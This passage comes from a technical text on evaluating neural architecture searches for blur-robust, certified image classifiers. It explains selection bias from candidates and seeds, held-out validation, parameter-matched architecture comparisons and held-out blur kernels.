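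If 100 candidates all have a true certified accuracy of 60% and each is tested on its own 1,000 images, their measured scores will scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the highest will typically be near 64%. With 50 images each, the highest will typically be near 77%. The search would report that highest score even though all the candidates are equally good.

Testing all candidates on the same images reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If every pair of candidates disagrees on 10% of 1,000 shared images, the winner still scores almost 2 percentage points above the average candidate by luck.

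The remedy is to measure the winning network again on images the search did not use. For CIFAR-10, one could set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for choosing among candidates and use the test set only once, at the end. The corrected score will usually be lower, as it was for Kaulen and colleagues.

Random seeds inflate the best score in the same way when a search trains each candidate only once. If seeds alone give a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 100 equally good candidates gains another 1.25 points on average. Testing on new images doesn't correct this, because the weights from the lucky seed stay the same.

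A network that did well because of a lucky seed is still robust, so someone who needs only one certified network can keep it. Anyone who claims that its architecture is better has to train that architecture again from new seeds and report the average.

### A controlled comparison of architectures

A search finds the best-performing architecture among its candidates, but it doesn't show which features of that architecture matter. That requires comparing networks that differ in one feature at a time, such as depth, width, stride or layer type. The networks should have the same number of parameters and receive the same tuning effort.

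It is hard to match networks meaningfully by parameter count. In CNN5, a single fully connected layer holds about 97% of the parameters, so two versions could have almost equal totals and completely different convolutional layers. Changing a stride also changes the size of that layer. Averaging each channel over the whole image before the final layer in every network solves both problems, because the parameter count then no longer depends on the height and width of the feature maps.

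A 3 × 3 convolutional layer with *C* input and output channels has 9*C*² weights. The table shows some versions of a network body with nearly the same total number of weights.

| Feature varied | Version | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 layers of 64 channels | 147,456 |
| Depth | 8 layers of 45 channels | 145,800 |
| Width | 4 layers of 128 channels, in four separate groups | 147,456 |
| Stride | reference, with stride 2 in the first layer instead of the third | 147,456 |
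| Layer type | reference, with sigmoid instead of ReLU | 147,456 |

The deeper version has to be narrower, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth. The grouped version doubles the width at equal depth, but each filter takes input from only a quarter of the channels. Varying only depth or only width in a second set of networks, with unequal parameter counts, would help separate these effects. Fixed averaging before the first ReLU and max pooling in place of average pooling are also worth testing, and neither adds weights.

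Each version should get the same number of tuning trials. Equal hours would disadvantage wide networks, because their trials take longer. The number can't be very small. Kaulen and colleagues found that 50 trials per seed usually came close to the final front, but for SABR on Tiny ImageNet the area under the front still grew by 7% between 50 and 75. One should then retrain the chosen settings with at least three new seeds, or more if the scores vary widely.

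Three scores are worth recording for each trained network: accuracy at eleven blur strengths, certified accuracy from a single pass, and certified accuracy from the splitting verifier. If added depth lowers only the single-pass score, it loosens the bounds without making the network less robust. If it lowers all three, the deeper networks handle blur worse.

Some kernels should stay out of training, tuning and selection. If the search uses motion blur at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° with sizes 3 and 7, the final test could use motion blur at 22.5° and 67.5° with sizes 5 and 9, plus a round out-of-focus blur. The one-variable recipe works for all of these kernels.

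Holding out only one diagonal would make the test too easy. Training on CIFAR-10 usually includes random left-to-right flips, and blurring a flipped image along the rising diagonal gives the mirror image of the original blurred along the falling one, so the network would in effect have trained on both. An architecture that leads on the search kernels but loses its lead at 22.5° has probably adapted to particular directions of blur, and its advantage would not extend to a camera that shakes at other angles.
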